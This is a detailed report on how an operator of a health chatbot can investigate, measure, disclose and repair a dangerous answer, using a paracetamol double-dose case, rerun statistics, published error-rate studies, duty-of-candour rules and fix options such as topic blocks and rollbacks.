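A careless reconstruction can give a badly wrong answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and uses the results to forecast how often that model will misbehave after release. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, about 21 times lower than the real figure of 35.2. The main cause seems to have been differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An operator that reruns the paracetamol question without the retrieved passages or the user's memory could be just as far off.

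The saved copy contains somebody's health information, so only the people working on the case should be able to open it.

### Grading what could happen

A pharmacist or doctor should judge the paracetamol answer, because a support worker or engineer could easily find it reasonable. The assistant's own confidence doesn't help in judging it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage* (2026) tested 15 frontier AI chatbots by having them rate how urgent each case was and how sure they were. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 answers that underrated an emergency.

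The clinician should grade the worst plausible outcome for someone who follows the advice, and ask how soon it could happen and whether doctors could reverse it. The table shows how this might work. Physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues supplied the worst outcomes in the last four rows; the other judgements are illustrative.

| Advice | Worst outcome | How soon | Reversible? | Grade |
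|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take two paracetamol products at full dose | Liver failure | A day or more | Usually, if treated within hours | Critical |
| Gently shake a child's head to get playdough out of an ear (GPT-4o) | Brain damage | At once | Perhaps not | Critical |
| Put diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids (Llama) | Eye damage | Hours | Often, with treatment | High |
| Breastfeed right after pumping to keep up the milk supply (Gemini) | Weight loss in the baby | Days to weeks | Usually | Medium |
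| General fertility tips that leave out the usual first steps (Gemini) | A longer wait to conceive | Months | Partly | Low |

Both critical answers justify an immediate restriction, but only the paracetamol answer leaves hours in which a warning could still prevent the injury.

An operator should grade a flagged answer by the harm it could do, rather than wait until somebody is hurt and grade the injury. The same answer can be harmless for one person and toxic for another, as with the paracetamol doses. The FDA's health hazard evaluation likewise covers what a faulty device could do as well as what it has done. Having no injuries on record is a poor reason to lower the grade, because injuries are slow to come to light, if they ever do. Draelos and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. An actual injury should still speed up the response,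 since a person needs help and the operator now knows that people act on the advice.

The word "plausible" needs a limit. When someone asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o advised staying calm, watching the child and calling a paediatrician. The physician gave death as the worst case, because the child might really have swallowed a button battery. If graders count every outcome they can imagine, nearly all health answers will be graded critical and the grades will be useless. As with the malfunction rule adapted from devices, the clinician should instead ask whether they would expect the outcome in at least one person if everyone exposed followed the answer. By that test, the penny answer might be low-grade if ten parents saw it and critical if 100,000 did, so the clinician should revisit the grade once the exposure is known.

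Clinicians will sometimes disagree about how serious an error is. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical triage chatbots on simulated patients, describes a dispute in Kenya over a case of vaginal bleeding. The chatbot had referred the patient for clinician review instead of emergency care. The evaluators graded this as one level too low, while the project's clinical lead called it a miss.

A written scale and some practice help reviewers agree on how serious an answer is. Xiao and colleagues used a safety scale from 3 (safe) to 0 (clear potential for serious harm), and their two physicians practised on 70 answers before the real test. When they then judged whether answers contained a major safety error, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A third physician settled the important disagreements. An operator may not have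 a third physician available late on a weekend night, so if the first two disagree, it should act on the more severe grade until one is available.

### Rerunning the conversation

To estimate how often the fault recurs, the engineer restores the saved set-up, feeds in the conversation up to the woman's question, and has the model answer it repeatedly from that same point. If a clinician finds six of 200 answers unsafe, the estimated rate is 3%.

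Another 200 reruns might give three unsafe answers, or ten. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. If the true rate were 1.1%, six or more unsafe answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time. If it were 6.4%, six or fewer would be equally rare. Rates between those limits are reasonably compatible with the result.

Suppose users have 40,000 similar conversations a week. At a 3% rate, about 1,200 of them would contain the unsafe answer, and the interval gives a range of roughly 440 to 2,570. If a quarter of those users followed the advice for a whole day, which is a guess, 300 people a week would take 8 g of paracetamol. Even 440 unsafe answers a week would be a good reason to act.

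If all 200 reruns are safe, the estimated rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be well above zero. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on a fault's rate when none of *n* trials shows the fault. For 200 reruns, that limit is 1.5%, or 600 unsafe answers a week.

The rule comes from the probability that every rerun is safe. If the unsafe answer has probability *p*, one rerun is safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all 200 are safe with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. We set this equal to 0.05 to find the value of *p* at which 200 safe reruns would have only a 5% chance. For *n* reruns and small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So *np* must be about 3, which makes *p* about 3 ÷ *n*.

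| Reruns | Unsafe | Estimated rate | 95% limits | Unsafe answers a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | Up to 15% | Up to 6,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | Up to 1.5% | Up to 600 |
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% | 440 to 2,570 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 2.3% to 3.8% | 920 to 1,540 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 40 |

The first row matters most for a busy team. Someone who asks the question 20 more times, gets 20 safe answers and closes the flag could be leaving thousands of people a week at risk.

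The engineer shouldn't add the original answer to the count and report a rate of 1 in 201. The sister flagged that answer because it was dangerous, so it wasn't randomly chosen. It still proves that the rate was above zero, at least in the set-up the woman was using.

Reading 200 answers at a minute each takes a clinician more than three hours. Another AI model can do the first pass, but its mistakes matter when the fault is rare. If it wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as dangerous, it will mark about two in every 200 even after the fault is gone. A clinician should therefore read every answer it marks as dangerous, plus a random sample of the rest.

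### Changing the question

These intervals cover only random variation between reruns of one exact conversation. The other 39,999 people that week will word their questions differently, which can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each while keeping the meaning. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a fairly small model, rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. Those were malicious requests to small models, so innocent health questions may be less sensitive to wording, but 200 safe reruns of one sentence are still weak evidence about similar sentences.

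Newer and larger models are also less reliable across variations than a single try suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants. Repetition alone explains much of that drop, since four independent tries at 97% each would all succeed only 89% of the time. Images were involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures may not carry over to written medical advice. But the chance of at least one error still grows with repeated use, which matters for a user who asks an assistant about her medicines every week for a year and needs every answer to be right.

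The test set for the paracetamol fault should therefore include:

- **Rephrasings**, with brand names, spelling mistakes, and questions from people who don't know that either product contains paracetamol.
- **Other languages** that the assistant's users speak, with the local names for the drug.
- **Long conversations**, in which the question comes after an hour of talk about something else, or the user has already said that she wants to take both.

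Evidence on languages other than English is fairly thin. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, lists non-English use and medication safety as topics for future research.

For long conversations, testers can replay real ones up to the last question, or have a second AI model play the patient and answer the assistant's follow-up questions. *SIM-UT* based its simulated patients on real conversations in Kenya, South Africa and India. Real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the project concluded that it also needed live monitoring.

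Running 40 versions of the question five times each is usually better than running one version 200 times. The operator can then weight the results by how common each version is. Suppose that in half of the 40,000 conversations the user names both products, and the assistant fails 3% of the time. In another 40% the user asks more vaguely, and it fails 0.5% of the time. The remaining 10% are long conversations, in which it fails 10% of the time. The overall rate is 1.5% + 0.2% + 1.0% = 2.7%, or 1,080 unsafe answers a week. Long conversations are a tenth of the traffic but produce more than a third of the unsafe answers, and a tester who used only new chats would miss all of those.

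### Searching the logs

The best source for the figure of 40,000 is the operator's own logs. Staff can search for conversations that mention two products containing paracetamol, then use software that compares meanings to find relevant questions that the keyword search missed. A clinician reads a random sample of the answers, and the same statistics apply as for reruns. Because these are real answers, nobody has to reconstruct the set-up. The search can also show when the fault first appeared, which may point to a particular update.

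A search will miss some cases. Staff can estimate how many by checking whether it finds the flagged conversation and a set of test conversations they have added. If it finds 80 of 100 test conversations, the true number of cases is probably about a quarter higher than the number found.

Privacy sets tighter limits on which conversations can be counted. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. A safety team investigating a dangerous answer may have wider access than researchers, depending on the law and the operator's terms, but its logs will probably have similar gaps. If the logs cover 60% of conversations and contain 40,000 similar to the flagged one,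 the total would be about 67,000, assuming such conversations are equally common in the missing 40%. That assumption may be wrong, because people may prefer a temporary chat for an embarrassing symptom. Scott Winters sent ChatGPT a photo from the bathroom floor, so a dataset without attachments would probably omit his conversation.

OpenAI also removed account details before the analysis. That is sensible for measuring a rate, but nobody can then use the data to find the people who need a warning. An operator could keep the link to each account in a separate system and open it only for cases that a clinician has graded critical or high. Software can do most of the searching and counting, so staff need to read only the sample.

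### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

If a fault could kill someone, even 3,000 safe reruns may not be enough, because the assistant could still be giving 40 unsafe answers a week. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often rarer failures happen without millions of reruns.

Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they count each harmful answer as the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If 50 of 500 answers from the copy are dangerous, and the original is a thousandth as likely to write each of them, each counts as 0.001. The total is 0.05, and the estimated rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Ruling out a rate that low by rerunning the original model would take about 30,000 tries. The researchers did estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But their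 method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so an operator that rents a model would have to ask the developer to do it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a set of test questions to predict how likely the riskiest question in a far larger set is to get a harmful answer. For each test question, they estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Among the riskiest questions, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

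When 900 questions about making dangerous substances were used to predict the highest failure rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but a forecast that the riskiest wording fails 1% of the time could still mean 0.1% or 10%. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users really ask.

An operator with good logs can replay many recent conversations about medicines, as OpenAI does before a release. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from replaying conversations for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. But the forecasts were better in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, so replaying is most useful after an update, when rates may have changed. Public collections of chats gave weaker but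 still informative forecasts, so outside researchers could run similar checks.

### Pooling flags that look unrelated

An operator may receive one flag about paracetamol, another about two allergy tablets with the same active ingredient, and a third about caffeine pills and energy drinks. In each case, the assistant failed to notice the same substance in two products and add up the doses. Filing the flags by that failure rather than by topic makes them look like one fault with much higher exposure instead of three isolated mistakes.

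In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose capability-based monitoring, which groups problems by the ability that tasks share, such as summarising or reasoning. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Staff report missing information in all three, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the model drops information once the input exceeds a certain length, and a single change fixes all three tasks.

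A weakness of this proposal is that a person who looks through enough flags will, by chance, find some that seem related. The operator should treat a group as a guess and test it on new cases. Here, an engineer could try 20 other pairs of products that share an ingredient. If the assistant handles them well, the three flags were probably separate mistakes.

Kellogg and colleagues also recommend checking related models when one model shows a weakness, because many share similar training data and vendors may change a model without telling customers. The pharmacy chain that rents its model would therefore repeat the tests whenever the developer announces an update, and at regular intervals in case there are unannounced changes.

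### How often are medical answers unsafe?

Published error rates give the operator some idea of what to expect before it has done its own reruns. Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions that patients might ask, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to four chatbots. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of GPT-4o's, the highest rate of the four. Only one physician judged each answer, and an answer counted as unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it, even slightly. Developers have since replaced all four models.

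Xiao and colleagues have the newest results, from July 2026. They asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 the same 150 questions about breathing problems, twice each. In the first round, major safety errors appeared in 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of answers respectively. Among the 50 high-risk questions, where the patient needed emergency care, the rates were 8%, 14% and 22%. The two answers to a question were clinically consistent 94%, 89% and 85% of the time, though both could be wrong.

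The two studies don't show that chatbots have become a little safer, because they used different questions and defined errors differently. A third of the questions in the newer test were also deliberately high-risk. ChatGPT-5.5 made four of its five major errors on those 50 questions and one on the other 100. If only 5% of real questions were high-risk, its overall rate of major errors would be about 1.4%, though that estimate is very rough because it is based on only five errors.

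The most widely reported result is much worse. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health underrated 33 of 64 emergency cases (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. But the 64 answers came from 16 versions each of four descriptions, which covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. So the study found a severe, repeatable fault with one kind of asthma attack, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, and including those would lower the rate to 17%.

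The format of the test also matters. Ramaswamy's team told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the basic version of the same four descriptions. The models underrated the emergency in 17% of answers with the original format and in 50% when they could reply freely to a more natural message. The free replies that were marked as underrating it all recommended care the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had nothing closer. On a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only four of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

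An operator should therefore test its assistant in the format its users see, and have a clinician check how the graders turn prose into a score. The two AI judges in this replication agreed on only 13 of 24 deliberately difficult answers. A physician's label matched both judges on only four of the 23 answers that could be compared, mostly because the physician disagreed with the benchmark's standard of care.

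### Does a known fault matter less?

Drug companies get more time to report a serious reaction if the label already lists it. An operator might likewise want to allow itself more time when it receives its tenth flag about combined painkillers. This has some merit, because duplicate reports could hide a new danger and the operator has already done most of the investigation. The US rules on device complaints make a similar allowance.

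But a reaction is "expected" because regulators have weighed it against the drug's benefits, and the label warns doctors about it. Usually nobody has done either for an assistant's known fault. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't warn the woman with the cold that it gets paracetamol wrong. Xiao and colleagues gave chatbots no credit for such disclaimers when the advice was unsafe. Repeated flags may also mean that exposure is growing or that an earlier repair has failed. An operator that already knew about the danger has less excuse for delay.

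So the operator should decide how much to investigate a flag based on whether the fault is new, but keep the severity grade the same. A known fault should get more investigation if the operator believed it had fixed it, or if the fault has become more common than the rate the operator had knowingly accepted. Reruns can test whether the rate has risen. If a senior clinician has accepted a remaining rate of one in 1,000 for a medium-grade fault, 200 reruns at that rate would produce two or more unsafe answers less than 2% of the time, so two are enough to reopen the case.

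## Should the affected user be told?

The operator should warn the woman with the cold at once if it can reach her, because she may be about to take another double dose while the engineer is still rerunning the question. It should explain the error later, when it knows what went wrong. It also needs to notify other people who received similar advice. If it waits to put all of this into one message, the warning will come too late.

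| Message | Recipient | Suggested timing | What the operator needs to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | The user in the flagged conversation | Within minutes of the clinical check | That the answer is probably dangerous |
| Later account | The same user, or her family if she has died | An update within a week, the rest when the investigation ends | What happened and what has changed |
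| Wider notice | Everyone who may have received similar advice | From the same night, most recent recipients first | Who they are |

### Why the warning can't wait

Suppose the woman took both remedies at noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., getting 2 g of paracetamol each time, and plans a fourth dose at midnight. Her sister flags the answer at 8 p.m., and by 11 p.m. the on-call clinician has seen that both products contain paracetamol. By then the woman has taken 6 g, or 120 mg per kilogram if she weighs 50 kg. The midnight dose would raise that to 160 mg per kilogram, above the level at which doctors expect a risk of serious toxicity.

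A warning at 11:05 p.m. could stop that dose. If the operator waited for 200 reruns, a clinician would not finish reading them until about 2:20 a.m. The reruns would help show how many other people are at risk, but that doesn't change what the user should do. She also needs advice about the 6 g she has already taken, which is over the daily limit, because the antidote works best before symptoms appear.

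### What drug and device companies send

A drug company usually doesn't know which patients take its product, so it sends its main safety letter to doctors and other health professionals. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XV* (2017) calls for a letter when health professionals need to act at once or change their practice, for example because a medicine has lost its licence or has a new maximum dose for safety reasons. Under the guideline, companies should also consider writing about an important possible risk that regulators are still assessing. Such a letter should encourage doctors to watch for the problem and report it, and may explain how to reduce the risk.

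Drug regulators therefore accept that a warning can come before proof. They want the company to be open in its letter about what is uncertain, since an early warning can confuse people. The company must explain why it is writing and what readers should do, and it can't include advertising. A chatbot operator likewise should not use a correction to promote its newest model. The drug company and the regulator agree on the wording, recipients and timetable beforehand, which would be impossible for a chatbot incident that needs a response outside working hours.

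Device manufacturers in the EU have to send users a field safety notice, without delay, when they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the notice must contain:

- enough detail to identify the device and the manufacturer
- the reason for the action, including the malfunction and the risks it creates
- everything that users need to do

The manufacturer must explain the reason clearly and must not understate the risk. It normally shows the authorities a draft first, but can skip this in urgent cases. An operator could adopt these rules almost unchanged. A message saying only "We have improved how our assistant handles medicines" would break them, because it would not tell users that they might have taken an overdose.

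Safety letters to doctors vary in their effect, according to a review by Monster and Mol (2025). One weakness is that the doctor has to read the letter and then pass the advice on. A chatbot operator can often show its warning directly to the person who received the bad answer.

### The duty of candour

Health and care providers in England have a legal duty to be open with patients, known as the duty of candour. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces this duty, and its guidance, *Regulation 20* (2022), includes a case much like the paracetamol one. Staff on a mental health ward mistakenly gave a patient double her normal dose of lithium for several days. She developed lithium toxicity, needed inpatient care and recovered fully.

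That case requires a formal procedure because something unintended happened during regulated care and caused significant harm. It would do so even if nobody had been at fault. As soon as reasonably practicable, the provider must:

1. tell the patient in person
2. apologise
3. give a true account of what it knows so far
4. explain what further enquiries it plans
5. follow up in writing, including the results of those enquiries
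6. keep a record of all this

The provider must also offer reasonable support, such as an interpreter or an advocate. If it can't reach the patient, it must record its attempts. The duty also applies when a provider discovers an old incident during a large patient recall.

Near misses don't trigger the procedure. But for NHS trusts the rule includes harm that may show up later, so it seems to cover a woman who has taken 6 g of paracetamol and feels fine. The duty applies only to providers that the CQC regulates, so it doesn't bind the operator of a general chatbot.

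Many people doubt that healthcare providers follow the duty of candour. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports that 23% of respondents thought providers complied correctly after an incident. The figure was 39% among health and care professionals, 4% among patients and zero among family members. There were only 261 responses, and people with a bad experience had more reason to respond, so actual compliance could be much higher. Some respondents complained about impersonal letters written from templates. An AI operator needs a template for the urgent warning, where speed matters most, but a member of staff should write the later account for the individual user.

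### Does disclosure lead to more lawsuits?

Some American hospitals disclose errors, investigate them and offer compensation before the patient asks for it. The best-known programme began at the University of Michigan in 2001. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compared claims against the university's health system before and after the programme began, using data from 1995 to 2007.

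The monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, a drop of 36% (95% confidence interval 5% to 56%). The monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 encounters, and total liability costs fell by 59%. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years.

These are large drops, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years anyway. The health system also had its own insurer and often accepted legal responsibility itself, which makes it easier to offer money quickly.

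*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) covers the cases that went through a similar programme in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2015. There were 989 cases, according to HealthyWomen's *Apologies go long way when medical errors occur*. Only 5% led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit, but 91% didn't meet the programme's criteria for compensation, so many of those patients may have had little to sue over. The median payment was $75,000.

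The later *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had such a programme with trends at similar hospitals that didn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other trends didn't change significantly, and none of the four did worse.

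LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz argue in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023) that this analysis has three serious statistical flaws. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), they write that the original researchers now say they never intended a causal analysis. They also object that a data agreement prevents outsiders from checking the results, and that the study ignored jumps in the outcomes right after a programme started.

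There is no good evidence that disclosure raises a hospital's costs, and only weak evidence that it lowers them. Less is known about whether it helps patients. Strong evidence on outcomes for patients and families has been lacking, according to a talk published by the Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts.

The hospital results apply only partly to chatbots. A hospital usually discloses an error to one patient, who may already suspect something went wrong. In the earlier example, 1,200 people a week received the unsafe paracetamol answer, and a notice would tell many of them for the first time that the assistant might have made them ill. Some would have a valid claim they would otherwise never have made. But a fast warning prevents injuries, which lead to the most expensive lawsuits.

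### What chatbot operators do now

There is no known case of an operator contacting a user to correct a harmful health answer, but the search consisted of only one news search and a check of OpenAI's own pages. Other operators may have a policy that it missed. The news search returned only lawsuits, including the Winters case and the Wan family's lawsuit, which Cara (2026) covers in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds*.

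OpenAI does contact a friend or relative in one situation. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes an optional OpenAI feature that lets an adult user name one person, who has to accept the invitation within a week. If automatic monitoring suggests that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then look at the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour, according to IT Brief UK. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that says suicide came up and suggests checking in, but it doesn't share the chat.

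OpenAI stresses that this is not an emergency service. It tells anyone worried about immediate safety to call the emergency services or a crisis helpline themselves.

The company therefore already has reviewers who can quickly read a worrying conversation and a way to send an alert by text, email or app. But the feature responds to what users say about suicide, so a calm question about cold remedies wouldn't trigger it, even if the answer was dangerous.

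### Objections to telling users

Some users have no account or never give a working email address, so the operator can't email them a correction. It can instead show the correction in the same conversation, directly below the bad answer, where they will see it when they return. The operator should also add the correction to the model's input, or the assistant may repeat the old advice when the user asks a follow-up. If the user isn't logged in, this works only while the browser keeps the session open.

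In the paracetamol case, the operator can also reply to the sister. It can tell her that two products that both contain paracetamol can add up to an overdose, and that anyone who has taken both should call 111. This is general medical advice and reveals nothing about the woman's chats. If nothing else works, the operator can publish a notice and record its attempts to reach the woman, as care providers do.

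**Private chats.** The clinician has to read the flagged exchange anyway to grade it. For the wider notice, software can do most of the searching and send the message. Some users will still dislike an operator searching their health questions, so the operator should explain the practice in advance and use the search only for safety. OpenAI's reviewers already read some conversations about suicide, which is at least as private a subject.

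**Warning fatigue.** People who get too many warnings may start to ignore them. This is a strong argument against attaching a disclaimer to every answer, but a much weaker one against rare, personal corrections. Suppose an operator with 200 million users finds 100 critical faults a year, and each gives 2,400 people a dangerous answer before staff stop it. Warning everyone affected would take 240,000 warnings a year, or about one for every 800 users. These figures are guesses, and an operator with far more faults would need to keep individual warnings for the worst of them.

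Lawyers may worry that a correction will be used against the company. The CQC says that saying sorry is not an admission of liability, in the public or the private sector. In the US, many states have laws that keep a medical practitioner's apology out of evidence. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a study by Ho and Liu that found malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with such a law. A chatbot operator couldn't count on that protection, because the laws were written for medical practitioners.

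The warning has to say that the answer was wrong, which is riskier in court than saying "we are sorry". But a jury would probably think worse of a company that knew about the danger and kept quiet. The lawyers should approve a template in advance so that staff can send the warning at any hour without waiting for them.

A message about liver damage will frighten some people, especially late at night. Clear instructions and a phone number help because they let the reader act straight away. Silence can also cause distress. In a 2018 consultation, people told the CQC that cover-ups and the lack of an apology had added to the harm they suffered.

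A partner or parent may see the message on the user's locked phone or through a shared account. That could be dangerous for a user who had asked about contraception or an HIV drug. The alert should therefore say only that there is an important safety correction and ask the user to open the app. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't contact relatives about an ordinary health question unless the user has agreed.

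### A sample message

This is what the woman might see when she opens the alert:

> **Please read this safety correction before you take any more cold medicine.** Today our assistant told you that you could take your capsules and your hot-drink powder together at full dose. That was wrong. Both contain paracetamol, and taking them together can seriously damage your liver. **Don't take any more of either for now.** If you have already taken both, **call NHS 111 now, even if you feel well.** Have the packets with you and tell them how much you took, when you took it and how much you weigh. If you feel seriously ill, call 999. We are sorry. We are still finding out why this happened and will write to you again by next Saturday. If you reply to this message, a member of our staff will answer.

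The heading comes first because the user may be about to take her next dose. It doesn't mention the assistant because the medicine matters more to her at that moment than the assistant's mistake.

The next paragraph identifies the exact advice, so she can't mistake the message for a general disclaimer. It also names the shared ingredient, which she can check on the packets if she doubts the message is genuine. "Can seriously damage your liver" is blunt, but "may not be suitable for everyone" would understate the risk.

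The instructions don't require her to work out whether she is over the limit, because the assistant got that calculation wrong. Some people who have taken both products only once will call 111 unnecessarily. The instructions include "even if you feel well" because symptoms come late. They include the dose, the times and her weight because a clinician needs these to judge the risk.

The apology and the promise of an update come last, since she can read them after she has called. If she replies, a person should answer, because she has good reason not to trust the assistant. The promised date commits the operator to sending the update, even if the operator can only report that the investigation is still going on. Once the cause is clear, the update should explain what failed, what the operator has changed and how she can get a copy of the conversation for her doctor.

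The message to the user should give the drug names and phone numbers used in their country. In the US, for example, it would say "acetaminophen" and give the number for poison control.

### How sure should the operator be?

False alarms do harm, so the operator shouldn't send a warning after every flag. Let *p* be the probability that the answer was dangerous, *C* the harm done by sending a warning, and *B* the average harm a warning prevents if the answer was dangerous. Sending a warning is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *B*.

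Suppose a warning takes up half an hour of the user's time in phone calls and worry. Suppose also that one in four people who get the dangerous answer follows it, and that a quick warning prevents a serious liver injury in one in 100 of those who do. Then one injury is prevented for every 400 warnings about answers that really were dangerous. If the injury is as bad as losing 14 months of life, or about 20,000 half-hours, the average benefit of such a warning, *B*, is 20,000 ÷ 400 = 50 half-hours. The operator should therefore send the warning if it thinks the chance that the answer was dangerous is more than 1 in 50, or 2%.

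All of these inputs are guesses. If the injury were only as bad as losing six weeks, the threshold would rise to about 20%, which is still far from certainty. A clinician who sees paracetamol on both labels would be much surer than either threshold requires. The threshold matters more in a case like Scott Winters's, where a doctor reading the chat might have put the chance that he needed urgent care at one in three, which would still have been well above 20%.

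The decision to warn a user is harder when a false alarm could itself injure someone. If an operator wrongly told a person with epilepsy that the dose of their medication was dangerous, they might stop taking it and have a seizure. It is usually better to give an instruction that is safe whether or not the warning is right, such as "don't change your dose, and speak to your doctor or pharmacist today", than to wait for more certainty.

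For the wider notice, the operator should search the answers and send the full warning only to people whose answer looks unsafe. In the earlier example, 40,000 conversations a week were about similar remedies and 3% of the answers were unsafe. Sending the full warning to all 40,000 would alarm about 38,800 people unnecessarily, and if many of them rang 111 on the same night, callers with real emergencies would have to wait.

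The operator should start with users who asked about combining cold remedies in the past two days, because most colds from a month ago are over. Advice on coming off a drug over several weeks would justify going back much further. If the operator can't check what the assistant told a user, it can show a less prominent notice in the app, asking the user to check both labels for paracetamol before combining cold remedies.

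## Can the fault be fixed while the assistant keeps running?

The fault can usually be fixed while the assistant keeps running, but the quickest fixes tend to cover the least. In the paracetamol case, the incident commander has by midnight restricted questions about combining painkillers. This prevents most new harm but also blocks safe questions, so the engineer needs a repair good enough for the restriction to be lifted.

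The table lists the main options, roughly from fastest to slowest. The rollback time comes from OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o. The other times are estimates that exclude testing.

| Fix | What it changes | Time | What it misses | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase or topic | Whether the assistant answers at all | Minutes | Other wordings, if the block is narrow | Safe questions on the same topic |
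| Change the system prompt | The instructions ahead of every conversation | Minutes to hours | Facts the model doesn't know | Answers on unrelated subjects |
| Add a filter | Which answers reach the user | Hours to days | Errors it can't recognise | Safe answers that resemble unsafe ones |
| Correct a retrieved source | The passages the model works from | Minutes to days | Errors the model learned in training | Answers that relied on a deleted page |
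| Roll back | The whole model or software version | About a day | Faults the older version shares | Improvements made since then |
| Retrain | The model itself | Days to weeks | Related mistakes missing from the training examples | Other abilities, or willingness to answer |

### Blocking the question

Blocking one exact question about paracetamol would be almost useless, because most people name a brand or misspell the drug. Blocking the whole topic works better, but it also blocks people who ask about paracetamol and ibuprofen, which most adults can safely take together. It even blocks someone who has already taken too much and wants to know what to do. The assistant should therefore show a fixed message in place of its usual answer. In a few minutes, a pharmacist can write a message that tells people to check both labels for paracetamol and to call 111 if they have taken both products.

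Google's handling of AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, shows how little a narrow block can cover. In early January 2026, the Guardian reported that several of these summaries gave misleading health information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*. A patient who avoided those foods might not take in enough calories to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

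Another summary answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a mass of numbers. It took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A seriously ill person could wrongly conclude from those numbers that their result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests" (LFTs). But slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced them, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Google said it was reviewing the new examples. Storyboard18 reported that, hours after the Guardian's article, the reworded searches no longer produced summaries either, though Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its conversational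 search.

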